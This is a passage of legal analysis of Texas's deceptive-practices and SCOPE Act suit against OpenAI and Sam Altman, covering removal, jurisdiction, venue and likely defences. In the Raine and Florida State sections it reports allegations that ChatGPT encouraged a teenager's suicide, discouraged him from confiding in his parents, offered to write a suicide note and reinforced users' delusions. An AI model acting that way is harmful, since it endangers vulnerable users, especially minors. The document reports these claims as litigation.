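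OpenAI normally could not appeal a remand for lack of jurisdiction. Congress has made exceptions for a few kinds of cases, including some class actions and some suits against people acting for federal officers. If the judge kept the case, Texas would usually have to wait for an appealable ruling, such as the final judgment, to challenge that decision.

### Why the choice of court matters

Texans elect their state judges, while federal judges are appointed for life. In federal court, OpenAI could also ask a panel of judges to assign similar lawsuits from several states to one judge for their early stages. It can't do this while each case is in its own state's courts.

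Florida's suit against Snap suggests how much could depend on which court hears the Texas case. Florida sued under a state law that restricts minors' social media accounts. A federal judge, Mark Walker, refused to return the case to state court and denied Florida a temporary injunction because the law was probably unconstitutional (Bloomberg Government, *Florida Bid to Ban Kids From Snapchat Blocked by Federal Court*, 2025). Florida then argued before a federal appeals court that the case belonged in state court (Minsky, *Fla. Urges 11th Circ. To Remand Snap Inc. Suit To State Court*, 2025).

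New Mexico, by contrast, kept its suit against Meta out of federal court. It won a $375 million penalty from a jury and then, in August 2026, a $567 million order to address a public nuisance, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT* (2026). The two states relied on different laws and evidence, so the court alone does not explain the results, but a company in OpenAI's position would probably prefer Snap's experience to Meta's.

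### OpenAI's attempt in Florida

Florida's suit against OpenAI and Altman is the closest precedent for a removal to federal court in Texas. Florida filed it in state court in Highlands County and made ten claims, all under Florida law. Count IV drew on the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), a federal law on collecting data from children under 13. Florida alleged that OpenAI had broken the state's consumer protection law by collecting such data without notifying parents and getting their consent, as the federal rules require. It expressly disclaimed any claim under federal law.

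OpenAI removed the case to federal court on 2 July. It argued that Count IV really arose under federal law, because a court would have to decide whether OpenAI had violated COPPA. It also called the application of COPPA to AI research services a novel question. If OpenAI was right about that count, the federal court could have heard the other nine too, since federal judges can usually hear state claims related to a federal one.

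On 10 July Florida asked the judge, Aileen Cannon, to send the case back to state court. The state said it was not suing or seeking anything under COPPA, according to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026). It described the COPPA violations as one of several theories behind its consumer protection claims, alongside allegations about safety warnings, product testing and reliability. It also asked for its costs and legal fees, arguing that OpenAI had no objectively reasonable basis for removing the case.

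Florida's lawyers called OpenAI's arguments "frivolous" and "preposterous" and accused the company of trying to delay the case, according to the legal news service Mealey's in *Florida Says Negligence Suit Belongs In State Court And OpenAI Knows It* (2026). The accusation of delay is hard to assess, because a defendant would file the same notice whether it sincerely wanted a federal judge or only wanted more time.

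The two sides finished their written arguments on 31 July, and Cannon had ruled by 10 September. She found that the federal court had no jurisdiction over state consumer protection claims based on a violation of federal law, Mealey's reported in *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026). She also rejected complete preemption, a doctrine that treats certain state claims as federal ones. Her order sent the claims against both Altman and the companies back to state court, according to Dickerson (2026), in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*.

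It is unclear whether Cannon made OpenAI pay Florida's fees. She could have rejected OpenAI's argument but still found it reasonable enough not to award them.

Florida asked the Highlands County court for a temporary injunction on 28 September, according to WLRN's *Uthmeier seeks halt to OpenAI development* (2026). The state wants to keep minors off ChatGPT and to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails, according to Stan's *Stop calling it safe* (2026). Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, lists the motion as under deliberation.

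OpenAI's removal kept the case out of state court for about ten weeks. Florida also waited to seek the injunction, which it could have requested in June. If OpenAI removed the Texas case to federal court, it might gain a similar delay, though the length could vary with the judge's speed and workload.

### Whether the Texas claims raise a federal question

As a rule, a case arises under federal law only if the plaintiff's own claim does. A defendant cannot create federal jurisdiction by raising a federal defence, even if everyone expects that defence to decide the case. OpenAI may well argue that federal law or the constitutional right to free speech defeats the Texas claims, but it would have to make those arguments in Collin County unless it had another ground for removing the case to federal court.

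The Supreme Court has allowed a narrow exception for state claims that depend on a federal issue. In *Grable & Sons v. Darue* (2005), federal tax officials had seized a company's land and sold it. The company sued the buyer under state law to recover the land, arguing that the officials had not given notice in the way a federal tax statute required. The Court held that a federal court could hear the case, because ownership of the land depended on what the federal statute meant. Under the test that came out of that decision, the federal issue must meet four conditions:

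- the plaintiff's claim necessarily depends on it;
- the two sides actually dispute it;
- it matters to the federal system as a whole, and not only to the parties;
- a federal court can decide it without upsetting the balance Congress intended between federal and state courts.

OpenAI had a respectable argument on the first two conditions in Florida. Count IV, taken alone, seems to require a decision about COPPA, and the company disputed how that law applies to OpenAI. The last two conditions are harder to meet. In *Merrell Dow v. Thompson* (1986), families suing a drug company under state law argued that it was negligent because it broke federal labelling rules. The Supreme Court held that this was not enough to bring their case into federal court. Many state claims borrow a federal standard in this way, and federal courts would receive many more cases if each one qualified.

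Unlike the drug labelling rules, COPPA lets state attorneys general sue under it in federal court. This helps OpenAI because it shows that Congress expected federal judges to hear some disputes of this kind. But states do not have to use that right, and Florida chose to rely on its own law.

OpenAI appears to have an even weaker argument against Texas. As Bot Mutiny describes the state's two counts, neither depends on COPPA. The petition might still mention COPPA as background, but that would not meet the first condition. Texas can try to prove that OpenAI failed to verify parents or misled consumers without showing that the company broke any federal law.

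That could change if Texas amended its petition. A defendant generally gets another 30 days to remove a case when an amendment first makes it removable. If Nathan Johnson, the incoming attorney general, wanted to add a claim about data from children under 13, he would have good reason to base it on Texas law alone.

Complete preemption is unlikely to help OpenAI either. This doctrine applies when Congress has taken over a subject so thoroughly that any claim about it counts as federal, whatever the plaintiff calls it. Ordinary preemption is only a defence against a state claim and does not move the case to federal court. The Supreme Court has found complete preemption under very few federal laws, including those on employee benefit plans and on the interest that national banks charge. COPPA is a poor candidate because it displaces only inconsistent state rules, and Congress has passed no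 general AI statute that takes over consumer claims about chatbots.

Cannon's ruling would not bind a federal judge in Texas, which is in a different district and under a different appeals court. But the judge would probably consider it, because it involved the same company and a stronger argument for removal. The ruling would also make a fee award more likely, since OpenAI would find it harder to defend a weaker version of an argument it had just lost. Ashley Keller's firm represents both Florida and Texas, so Texas's lawyers would not have to prepare their opposition from scratch.

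### Citizenship and class actions

Federal courts can also hear disputes over more than $75,000 between citizens of different states, even if only state law is involved. Lawyers call this diversity jurisdiction. The Supreme Court has long held that a state is not a citizen of itself or of any other state, so there is no diversity when a state such as Texas sues a California company in its own interest.

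OpenAI could argue that the real plaintiffs are the Texans who used ChatGPT, and that the attorney general is only acting for them. That would be difficult because the petition seeks civil penalties, which go to the state, and an injunction, which would protect the public in general. The argument would be stronger if Texas were mainly trying to recover money for particular customers.

Even if a judge accepted that argument, OpenAI would have to disclose who owns it. A limited liability company (LLC) has the citizenship of each of its members (owners). The Florida Attorney General's Office named three LLCs in the OpenAI group as defendants, along with OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If any LLC that Texas sued had a member from Texas, even through a chain of other companies, it would share citizenship with the Texan consumers, which would defeat diversity jurisdiction.

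OpenAI has given up a removal over this problem before. In 2023 a Georgia radio host sued one of its LLCs for defamation because ChatGPT had produced false information about him. The company moved the case to federal court, but then said it was "not in a position to provide further information" about its membership. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Defamation Suit Gets Sent Back to Georgia State Court* (2023) reports that the judge returned the case to Georgia's courts. The headline of Law360's *OpenAI Ducks Fees As Ga. Defamation Suit Is Remanded* indicates that OpenAI avoided paying the host's fees. OpenAI's ownership has changed since then, so it might be more willing to disclose its members now.

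The Class Action Fairness Act, a 2005 federal law, makes it easier to remove large group lawsuits from state to federal court. It covers class actions, in which one person sues for many others under special rules, and mass actions, in which at least 100 people bring claims together. Texas has sued alone and under its own enforcement statute, so its case is probably neither.

The Supreme Court decided a similar case, *Mississippi v. AU Optronics*, in 2014. Mississippi sued makers of display screens for fixing prices, seeking penalties and compensation for its residents. The companies argued that more than 100 consumers were the real plaintiffs. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Mississippi and Texas, agreed, but the Supreme Court unanimously reversed because the state was the only plaintiff. Texas has an easier case than Mississippi did if it is seeking penalties and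 injunctions rather than compensation for consumers.

### The eight October suits

It is unclear whether OpenAI has removed to federal court any of the suits that eight other states filed on 14 October. The company could treat the suits differently because their claims are not identical. If Arkansas or Montana relies on COPPA for its claim about children's data, OpenAI could repeat the argument it made in Florida.

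The eight states fall under four federal appeals courts, none of which covers Florida or Texas. If a federal judge in one of those states kept a case in federal court, OpenAI could cite that decision to counter Cannon's. The decision would help OpenAI in Texas only if the judge relied on something that the Texas petition also contains. For example, a ruling about a COPPA claim in Arkansas would have little bearing on Texas's claim that OpenAI exaggerated ChatGPT's reliability.

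### Whether Collin County is the right place

Venue means the county where a case belongs. Under section 17.47, the attorney general can file a DTPA suit in a county where the defendant lives, has its principal place of business or has done business, or where the transaction in question took place. If both sides agree, the case can also go to Travis County, which contains the state capital, Austin.

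Texas probably relies on the business OpenAI has done in Collin County. The county has more than a million residents, and very likely at least one of them has paid for ChatGPT. Altman may never have done business there himself, but that might not matter. When a plaintiff shows that a county is proper for one defendant, Texas law generally lets it sue the others there too, provided the claims arise from the same events.

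Paxton has filed several of his technology cases in the county. Besides Snap, he sued the messaging platform Discord there in May 2026, accusing it of exposing children to predators and deceiving users about safety, as The Texas Tribune (2026) reported. A plaintiff may choose among the permitted counties for tactical reasons, so this pattern is not evidence that the venue is wrong.

OpenAI could challenge the choice of Collin County by filing a motion to transfer venue, arguing that the law does not permit the case to be brought there, that another county would be fairer and more convenient for the parties and witnesses, or that it could not get an impartial trial there. If OpenAI specifically denied having done business in the county, Texas would have to supply some evidence that it had. A sworn statement from one local subscriber might supply much of that evidence.

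OpenAI must file a motion to transfer venue before its answer or together with it, or it loses its objection to an improper county. Each side is normally entitled to 45 days' notice of the hearing, which could add several weeks to the case. At most, the motion would move the trial to another Texas county, where OpenAI would face the same attorney general under the same state law. A transfer would therefore be much less useful to the company than removal, unless it has particular concerns about Collin County's judges or juries.

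### Why Altman must object first

A court also needs personal jurisdiction, which is power over the person or company being sued. In Texas, a defendant from another state can contest it by filing a special appearance, a sworn motion to dismiss the claims against them for lack of personal jurisdiction.

Rule 120a of the Texas Rules of Civil Procedure requires Altman to file his special appearance before any other request or reply. If he first asked the court to rule on something else, the law would treat him as having accepted its authority over him. If his lawyers filed a general denial on Monday and a special appearance on Tuesday, his objection to the court's authority would probably fail, however little he had to do with Texas. They could safely put both in one document, as long as the special appearance came first and the denial was subject to it.

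A venue motion comes next, then the answer. If the case went to federal court, Altman could still object to personal jurisdiction, but he would have to do so under the federal rules, in his first motion or his answer.

Texas could ask the judge to delay ruling while it gathered evidence about Altman's connections with the state, including by questioning him under oath. His lawyers might therefore decide the motion was not worth the trouble. Whichever side lost the motion could appeal immediately, probably to the Fifteenth Court of Appeals in Austin, which hears most civil appeals involving the state. The trial could not begin until that appeal was over, but other work on the case could continue.

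### What Texas would have to show about Altman

A court in the state where a person lives can hear almost any claim against them. Altman lives in California, so for a court in Texas to hear the claims against him, the state would have to show that he deliberately directed his own conduct at Texas and that its claims arise from that conduct or are closely related to it.

OpenAI's dealings with Texans do not automatically count as Altman's. In *Calder v. Jones* (1984), the Supreme Court said that judges must assess each defendant's contacts with a state individually, but that employees cannot escape jurisdiction merely because they were doing their jobs. A reporter and an editor in Florida had to defend a libel suit in California because they had worked on an article about a Californian and knew it would do most of its damage in California.

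Texas's strongest evidence would be that Altman told Texans ChatGPT was safe, for instance in a speech in Dallas or in advertising he approved for the state. A speech or visit about something else would be much less useful. If Altman visited OpenAI's large data centre project in Abilene to discuss electricity or construction, for example, that would have little to do with whether the company misled parents.

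Florida similarly alleges that Altman approved harmful ChatGPT features and promoted the product as safe throughout Florida, according to Law360's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI, Says ChatGPT Is Aiding Violence* (2026). If Texas relies on the same conduct, the promotion would probably be the better evidence, because Altman could have approved a feature in San Francisco without thinking about any particular state. He might say the same of his interviews, which anyone in the country could watch.

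Texas has a useful precedent against that reply in *State v. Volkswagen* (2023), where it sought penalties from German carmakers over software that interfered with emissions controls. The companies had arranged for updates to reach cars across the United States and argued that they had not singled out Texas. The Texas Supreme Court held that the state could sue them in its own courts, because conduct directed at the whole country can also be directed at Texas. The court relied heavily on the companies' control over the updates. To use the case against Altman, Texas would need to show that he personally had comparable control over what ChatGPT users in the state received, or over what OpenAI told them.

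There seems to be no news report of Altman contesting personal jurisdiction in Florida. The two founders of Character.AI did contest it there in 2025, arguing that they had no connection with the state, as Mealey's reported in *Individual Defendants Push Jurisdiction Flaws In AI Product Liability Suit* (2025). They also argued that the court had no reason to "pierce the corporate veil", or ignore the legal separation between a company and the people behind it. Garcia (2025), who sued the company over her son Sewell's death, cited her lawyers' opposition to one founder's motion in her testimony to the US Senate. In Texas, Altman's lawyers could argue much the same as the founders did.

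The OpenAI companies would have a harder time contesting jurisdiction. Netflix has argued in Collin County that a Texas court has no jurisdiction over decisions its executives made about 1,700 miles away, according to the newsletter Next TMT. But Netflix, like OpenAI, sells subscriptions to Texans, and the state's complaint is about what those customers received. A holding company or foundation in the OpenAI group that doesn't deal with users might have a better argument than the company that runs ChatGPT.

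If Altman won, Texas could continue against any companies left in the case and could try to sue him in California, but it would lose the chance to collect penalties from him in Collin County. An injunction against OpenAI would still bind him once he had notice of it, because a Texas injunction also binds a company's officers.

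## OpenAI's defences to the Texas claims

There are no reports of OpenAI filing a defence in Collin County, and its statement to reporters did not contest any particular allegation. But it could reuse some of its arguments from other lawsuits over ChatGPT. Its best argument may be that the SCOPE Act, the basis of the state's second count, does not cover ChatGPT, though no party is reported to have argued this yet. Its defences to the deceptive practices count look weaker because many of them address the charge that ChatGPT hurt someone, while Texas mainly accuses OpenAI of misleading people about its product.

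### Whether the SCOPE Act covers ChatGPT

Texas legislators wrote the SCOPE Act mainly for social media. It applies only to a digital service that meets three conditions in section 509.002 of the Texas Business and Commerce Code, and Texas has to show all three. The service must connect users "in a manner that allows users to socially interact with other users", let them create a public or semi-public profile for signing in and using the service, and let them post content that other users can see.

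OpenAI would probably defeat the second count if ChatGPT users could interact only with the software, but the company has added features that connect them with other people. Since 2023, users have been able to share links to their conversations. In November 2025, OpenAI introduced group chats, in which up to 20 people can talk to each other and to ChatGPT. Each participant sets up a short profile with a name, username and photo.

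| Condition | Texas's best evidence | OpenAI's likely reply |
|---|---|---|
| Users can interact socially with each other | Friends can talk to each other in a group chat | Most conversations involve one person, and ChatGPT does not introduce strangers |
| Users can create a public or semi-public profile for signing in and using the service | Group chat profiles | Only the group sees the profile, and nobody signs in with it |
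| Users can post content that others can see | Shared links and group chats | ChatGPT has no public feed, and users choose who gets a link |

Texas has a good case on posted content and a reasonable one on social interaction, because the statute sets no minimum for how much of a service must be social. The profile condition is harder for the state. A judge who reads "signing into and using" literally could rule for OpenAI on that condition alone.

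The Act took effect in September 2024, more than a year before ChatGPT had group chats. Even if group chats bring ChatGPT within the Act, Texas would have much less evidence of social interaction for the earlier period, so a judge could limit penalties to violations after November 2025.

OpenAI could also rely on an exemption. The Act does not cover a service that mainly provides content "primarily generated or selected by the digital service provider", as long as chat and other interactive features are incidental. OpenAI could say that its own software generates the answers and that group chats are a minor extra. Texas could reply that users help create the content by writing prompts, and that OpenAI promotes group chats as a way to use the product with friends.

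By 2025 the attorney general's office had several open investigations of AI developers under the Act, according to Hudson Cook's *Texas AG Opens Investigation into AI Developers for Allegedly Misleading Children*. But opening an investigation does not test the office's interpretation in court. Character.AI, one of the companies it investigated, also looks more like a social network than ChatGPT does, because its users publish characters for others to talk to.

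### What the Act requires on age and parents

If the Act does apply, OpenAI can argue that Texas is asking for more than the Act requires. Texas complains, among other things, that the paid version of ChatGPT asks for a user's age without verifying it. The Act generally requires a provider to register a user's age when the user opens an account, but it requires age verification only from services on which more than a third of the material is harmful to minors or obscene. ChatGPT is unlikely to fit that description.

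The registration duty also concerns accounts, so OpenAI could argue that it does not cover people who use ChatGPT without signing in. Texas could reply that this reading would let a company avoid the duty by not asking who its users are.

Many of the other duties protect only a "known minor", such as someone who registered as under 18. A 15-year-old who claimed to be 20 might not count unless a parent had told OpenAI the real age. Texas could argue that OpenAI also knows about minors through its age prediction software, but OpenAI would reply that estimating a user's age is not the same as knowing it.

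The state's position is stronger on parental verification. The Act requires a provider to use a commercially reasonable method to verify the identity of a person acting as a minor's parent and that person's relationship to the minor. Linking two accounts by invitation verifies neither. If a judge decides that the Act covers ChatGPT, this is probably the easiest violation for Texas to prove.

### The federal rulings on the SCOPE Act

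OpenAI could also argue that the Act is unconstitutional. Robert Pitman, a federal judge in Austin, has temporarily blocked parts of it in two cases. In August 2024, in a suit by two technology trade groups, he blocked a requirement to keep known minors from material that promotes suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and other dangers. He found that the requirement probably violated the First Amendment because it singled out speech by its content and used vague terms.

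In February 2025, in a case brought by a student group and others, Pitman also blocked restrictions on targeted advertising to minors and the age verification rule for services with a large share of harmful material. Texas appealed both orders to the Fifth Circuit. It is unclear whether that court has ruled, so Texas may have regained some of these powers.

The orders may not matter much in the OpenAI case. According to Bot Mutiny, Texas's second count relies on the rules about users' ages, verifying parents and parental tools. Pitman left those rules in force in 2024. Those rules are also harder to challenge on free-speech grounds than a duty to filter content, although OpenAI could argue that they burden teenagers' access to lawful information.

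An order won by someone else also may not protect OpenAI. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the US Supreme Court held that federal judges generally may not grant injunctions broader than needed to protect the plaintiffs in the case. OpenAI would probably have to bring its own constitutional challenge in Collin County, where the court could consider Pitman's reasoning but would not have to follow it.

In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court has since upheld a separate Texas law requiring pornographic websites to verify users' ages. Like a similar rule in the SCOPE Act, that law applies when more than a third of a site's material is harmful to minors, so the decision could help Texas revive the SCOPE Act rule. It would help less in defending a broad duty to filter discussions of suicide or eating disorders.

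### When a statement about safety is deceptive

For the first count, under the DTPA, Texas must show that OpenAI misled people, but it does not need to show that ChatGPT is a social service. Courts do not punish puffery, vague sales talk that a sensible buyer would not take as a statement of fact.

Two Texas cases show the difference between unlawful statements and opinion. In *Pennington v. Singleton* (1980), a man sold a used boat that he described as in "excellent condition" and "just like new". Its gear housing had a crack that an earlier repair had not properly fixed. The Texas Supreme Court held that the seller's statements broke the law, even though he had not known about the defect. In *Autohaus v. Aguilar* (1990), a salesman called a Mercedes the best engineered car in the world and said the buyer probably would not have mechanical trouble. A Dallas appeals court treated these remarks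 as opinion.

Texas courts usually consider how specific a statement was, whether the seller knew much more than the buyer, and whether the statement concerned present facts or the future. These factors would apply to a phrase such as "Built with safety in mind", from ChatGPT's parental controls page. Florida's complaint opens with a screenshot of the phrase, according to News From The States. There is no report that Texas quotes it, but the two states' filings share other sentences almost word for word, including one about a "web of deceit".

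OpenAI would argue that the phrase is not specific. It is not a guarantee that ChatGPT is safe, and the company could satisfy it by showing that its engineers had considered safety. Texas would respond that OpenAI knows far more than any parent about how it built ChatGPT, and that "built" describes something that has already happened. Texas could also argue that the phrase means more on a page for parents than it would in a general advertisement.

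OpenAI probably has the better argument if the phrase is read alone. But a jury could read it as part of a larger message to parents, and evidence that OpenAI had skipped safety tests to release a model sooner would make it look false. Texas's claim would be much stronger if the company had written that ChatGPT never gives teenagers advice on self-harm, because one conversation could disprove that.

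The eight states that sued on 14 October cite more specific statements. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), their complaints challenge the 12+ and 13+ age ratings OpenAI gave its app and its unfulfilled pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research. The ratings are useful to the states because parents rely on them to decide what a child may use. Because the pledge concerned the future, a state would normally have to show that OpenAI did not intend to keep it at the time.

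Texas also accuses OpenAI of failing to warn users. Under the DTPA's provision on withheld information, the state would have to show that the company knew of a danger and kept quiet to persuade people to use the product. In an August 2025 blog post, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could be "less reliable in long interactions". Texas could ask how long the company had known this before publishing it. OpenAI could cite the post as a warning to everyone who used ChatGPT afterwards, though few parents are likely to have read it.

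### Why Texas says it need not prove reliance or injury

Texas says that, unlike a consumer who sues, it need not prove reliance or injury, and the DTPA gives this position some support. In cases the attorney general brings, Texas courts must follow, as far as possible, federal interpretations of the law the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces against deceptive business practices. The FTC considers whether a statement is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning important enough to affect their choices. It does not have to find a consumer who believed the statement. When a company aims its marketing at a particular group, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand it.

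OpenAI's best reply is that these federal standards also limit the state. A document that users never saw, of the kind Bracewell and Syed warn Texas could sue over, is unlikely to have affected anyone's choices. OpenAI could say the same of an old interview with Altman. The parental controls page is a better target for Texas because it is written for people deciding whether to let a child use the product.

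OpenAI might also argue that the DTPA does not cover people who use ChatGPT for free, because the statute defines services as things people buy or lease. No party is reported to have raised this point. Texas has a good answer, since the statute's definition of trade also includes distributing any "thing of value". OpenAI also sells subscriptions, so the argument would not defeat the whole count.

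### The warnings in ChatGPT's terms of use

Texas alleges that OpenAI falsely presents ChatGPT as reliable. OpenAI answered a similar point in the defamation case that Georgia radio host Mark Walters brought in 2023. According to Ballard Spahr (2024), OpenAI noted in its motion to dismiss that its terms of use warned users that ChatGPT "is not fully reliable" and that they should take care with its output. It also argued that the journalist who had asked ChatGPT about Walters knew the answer was false.

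OpenAI won the case in May 2025 without a trial. Its law firm, Wilson Sonsini (2025), described it as the first defamation case against a generative AI company over its product's output. The judge relied partly on the warnings and on the journalist's disbelief.

The warnings would help OpenAI against Texas's reliability allegation, at least for users who saw them. But Walters had to show that a reader would take a particular false answer about him as fact, while Texas is challenging how OpenAI promoted ChatGPT in general. Under the FTC's approach, a warning in the small print does not always correct a prominent misleading claim. A parent also would not learn from a warning about factual mistakes that the chatbot might discuss suicide methods with a child.

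### The Raine case and the misuse defence

OpenAI has set out its defence to a suicide case most fully in California. Sixteen-year-old Adam Raine died in April 2025, and his parents sued the company and Altman that August, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him and helped him plan his death. OpenAI filed its answer on 25 November 2025. It called the death a tragedy but said ChatGPT had not caused it, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reported. OpenAI also said the chatbot had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it about suicidal thoughts going back several years before he used ChatGPT.

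OpenAI also blamed Raine's misuse of ChatGPT. Its terms bar people under 18 from using ChatGPT without a parent's permission, and bar all users from bypassing safeguards or seeking help with self-harm. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming a teenager for using ChatGPT in the way the company had programmed it to act. He said OpenAI's answer ignored evidence that the company had rushed the model to market, and that ChatGPT had discouraged Raine from confiding in his parents and, in his last hours, offered to write a suicide note.

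The 100 referrals are hard to interpret without knowing how many dangerous messages there were. The Raines' complaint alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content. If both numbers are right, ChatGPT may often have suggested help but given harmful replies at other times. The referrals also suggest that the software had detected a serious risk while the conversations continued.

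No verdict has been reported in the case. In February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy agreed to coordinate 12 lawsuits against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists the Raine case among them. The plaintiffs say ChatGPT is unreasonably dangerous and reinforced delusions or suicidal thoughts, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026).

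Lawyers filed four more suits in San Francisco on 14 October and expect them to join the group, Bernard and Hendrix reported. By late 2026, some of the families had taken their case to a San Francisco courtroom, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*.

The misuse defence could backfire in Texas. If OpenAI argues that teenagers used ChatGPT without their parents' permission, it will support the state's complaint that the company does too little to find out who its users are and whether a parent has agreed. OpenAI would also struggle to tell parents that its safeguards protect teenagers and then argue in court that a teenager who got past them was misusing the product.

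### Why causation matters less in Texas

Unlike the Raines, Texas does not have to prove that ChatGPT caused a death. For example, if a carmaker advertises its brakes as safe when it knows they are faulty, the advertisement is deceptive even if no one crashes.

OpenAI has made another argument about causation in a case that Texas cites. The widow of a man killed in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University sued the company in federal court in Florida. OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the case, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. It argued that it had no way of knowing the gunman's intentions and no legal duty to give a warning that might have stopped the attack. The company has also said publicly that ChatGPT gave factual answers available from public sources, according to PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*.

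Texas could show that OpenAI misled the public even if the company did not foresee the shooting. The state could ask whether OpenAI knew, when it promoted ChatGPT as safe, that the chatbot might answer questions from someone planning violence. But if ChatGPT gave only ordinary factual answers, the shooting is weak evidence that OpenAI's safety claims were false.

Causation would also affect the civil penalty if the state won. In setting the penalty, the jury must consider how serious the violation was and how much is needed to deter others. Jurors would probably set a higher penalty if they believed that ChatGPT had contributed to a death than if they had seen only an exaggerated web page. OpenAI therefore has good reason to contest the incidents, even though Texas does not need them to prove deception.

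OpenAI could also cite section 17.49 of the DTPA, which excludes most claims "for bodily injury or death", and argue that Texas has disguised a series of death cases as a consumer case. No party is reported to have made this argument. Texas would reply that it wants penalties for misleading statements, not compensation for injuries, and that looks like the better reading.

### Section 230

Section 230 is a 1996 federal law that protects online services from liability for content that someone else provided. If a user posts a lie on Facebook, the victim can generally sue the user but not Facebook. OpenAI invoked the law in its answer to the Raine lawsuit. To be protected by it, OpenAI must show that ChatGPT's replies are someone else's content.

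This protection is difficult for OpenAI to claim because it does not extend to a company that is even partly responsible for creating or developing the content. ChatGPT normally composes new sentences rather than displaying existing ones, though OpenAI could argue that it draws its answers from text other people wrote and shapes them to the user's prompt. The plaintiffs in the Florida State case argue that OpenAI markets a product that actively communicates with users and reasons, unlike a passive store of other people's information, according to Best Law Firms' *AI Companies Face Mounting Claims Over Real-World Harm*.

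No 2026 ruling seems to settle whether Section 230 covers a chatbot's output. In April, Richard Seeborg, a federal judge in California, refused to dismiss or pause a suit claiming that ChatGPT played a role in a man killing his mother and himself. But Seeborg was deciding whether the case overlapped too much with others in state court, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

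Even if OpenAI won on this question, much of the Texas case would survive. The company wrote its advertising and its page for parents. In *Barnes v. Yahoo* (2009), a woman's former boyfriend posted fake profiles of her, and a Yahoo employee promised to remove them but did not. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 blocked her negligence claim but not a claim based on Yahoo's promise. Texas could argue that OpenAI is likewise responsible for what it said about ChatGPT, regardless of who provided the chatbot's answers.

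Section 230 would be more useful against the allegation that ChatGPT pretends to have human emotions, because there the statements alleged to be misleading are ChatGPT's output. But to use it, OpenAI would argue that other people generate most of ChatGPT's content, which conflicts with its argument for the SCOPE Act's exemption, that it generates most of the content itself. Defendants may plead inconsistent defences, but the state would certainly point out the contradiction.

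### The First Amendment

OpenAI has also raised a free speech defence in the Florida State case. The widow replied that the company cannot use the First Amendment to shield its conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. There is no report of a ruling on this defence. Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output is protected speech.

The best-known ruling is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), in which Megan Garcia blamed Character.AI's chatbots for her 14-year-old son's suicide. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbots' words and its users' right to receive them. AP News' *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments* (2025) reports that Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss the case on that ground, "at least for now". She was not prepared to hold so early in the case that the chatbots' output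 was speech.

Tech Justice Law, whose lawyers represented Garcia, has summarised the ruling as meaning that the outputs are not protected because no human intended to express them. That goes further than Conway, who left the question open. *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), by the free-speech group FIRE, supported an early appeal on whether the First Amendment protects AI output. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case produced no appellate ruling on that question.

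Free speech is a poor defence to most of the first count, because the First Amendment does not protect false or misleading advertising. OpenAI could use it to defend statements that are not advertising, such as Altman's predictions about AI in an interview. Against the allegation about emotions, OpenAI could argue that a chatbot's words are speech and that Texas would be punishing the company partly for how those words express sympathy. The state would answer that it objects to deceiving customers about whether a machine has feelings, not to any opinion.

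### Preemption and the Texas AI law

Federal law displaces conflicting state law, a rule called preemption. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that he considered too burdensome. In it, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court and asked officials to propose a national standard for Congress to adopt.

The order would not give OpenAI much of a defence. A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, and Congress has not passed a general AI statute that would override these claims. Under the order, the proposed national standard should also leave states' child safety protections alone. The DTPA applies to every kind of business, so it does not single out AI in the way the order criticised. No party in Texas is reported to have relied on the order, and no 2026 ruling seems to treat it as a defence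 to a consumer protection suit.

OpenAI could argue more narrowly that COPPA, the federal law on young children's data, overrides the state's rules on parents. But a Texas duty to verify parents is broadly similar to the federal requirement of parental consent, and most of the teenagers in the Texas case are too old for COPPA to cover.

State law may offer a better version of this argument. A general Texas AI law, in force since January 2026, prohibits developing or deploying an AI system with the intent to encourage self-harm or crime. Before suing under that law, the attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix the violation. OpenAI could say that Texas is using the DTPA to avoid having to prove intent and wait 60 days. No party is reported to have argued this either. Texas could reply that the DTPA adds to other remedies, as the statute provides, and that misleading consumers is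 a separate offence from building a dangerous system.

### What a Rule 91a motion could decide

OpenAI could raise some of these defences early through a Rule 91a motion to dismiss. When ruling on the motion, the judge assumes that the allegations in the petition are true, unless no reasonable person could believe them, and does not consider other evidence. OpenAI could therefore use it to argue about what a law means, but not to prove that its safeguards work.

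OpenAI's most promising argument for early dismissal is that the SCOPE Act does not cover ChatGPT. If the petition does not describe any way for ChatGPT users to interact with each other, the judge could dismiss the second count without hearing witnesses. Texas could try to prevent this by amending its petition to add group chats, which the rule allows until three days before the hearing. If the petition already mentions group chats, the judge would probably want evidence about how people use them.

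The judge could also decide that a particular phrase is puffery. That would remove the phrase from the case but not the whole first count, as long as Texas alleges at least one specific false statement. The judge would normally have to leave for trial whether OpenAI knew about a danger and what parents would understand from a web page as a whole.

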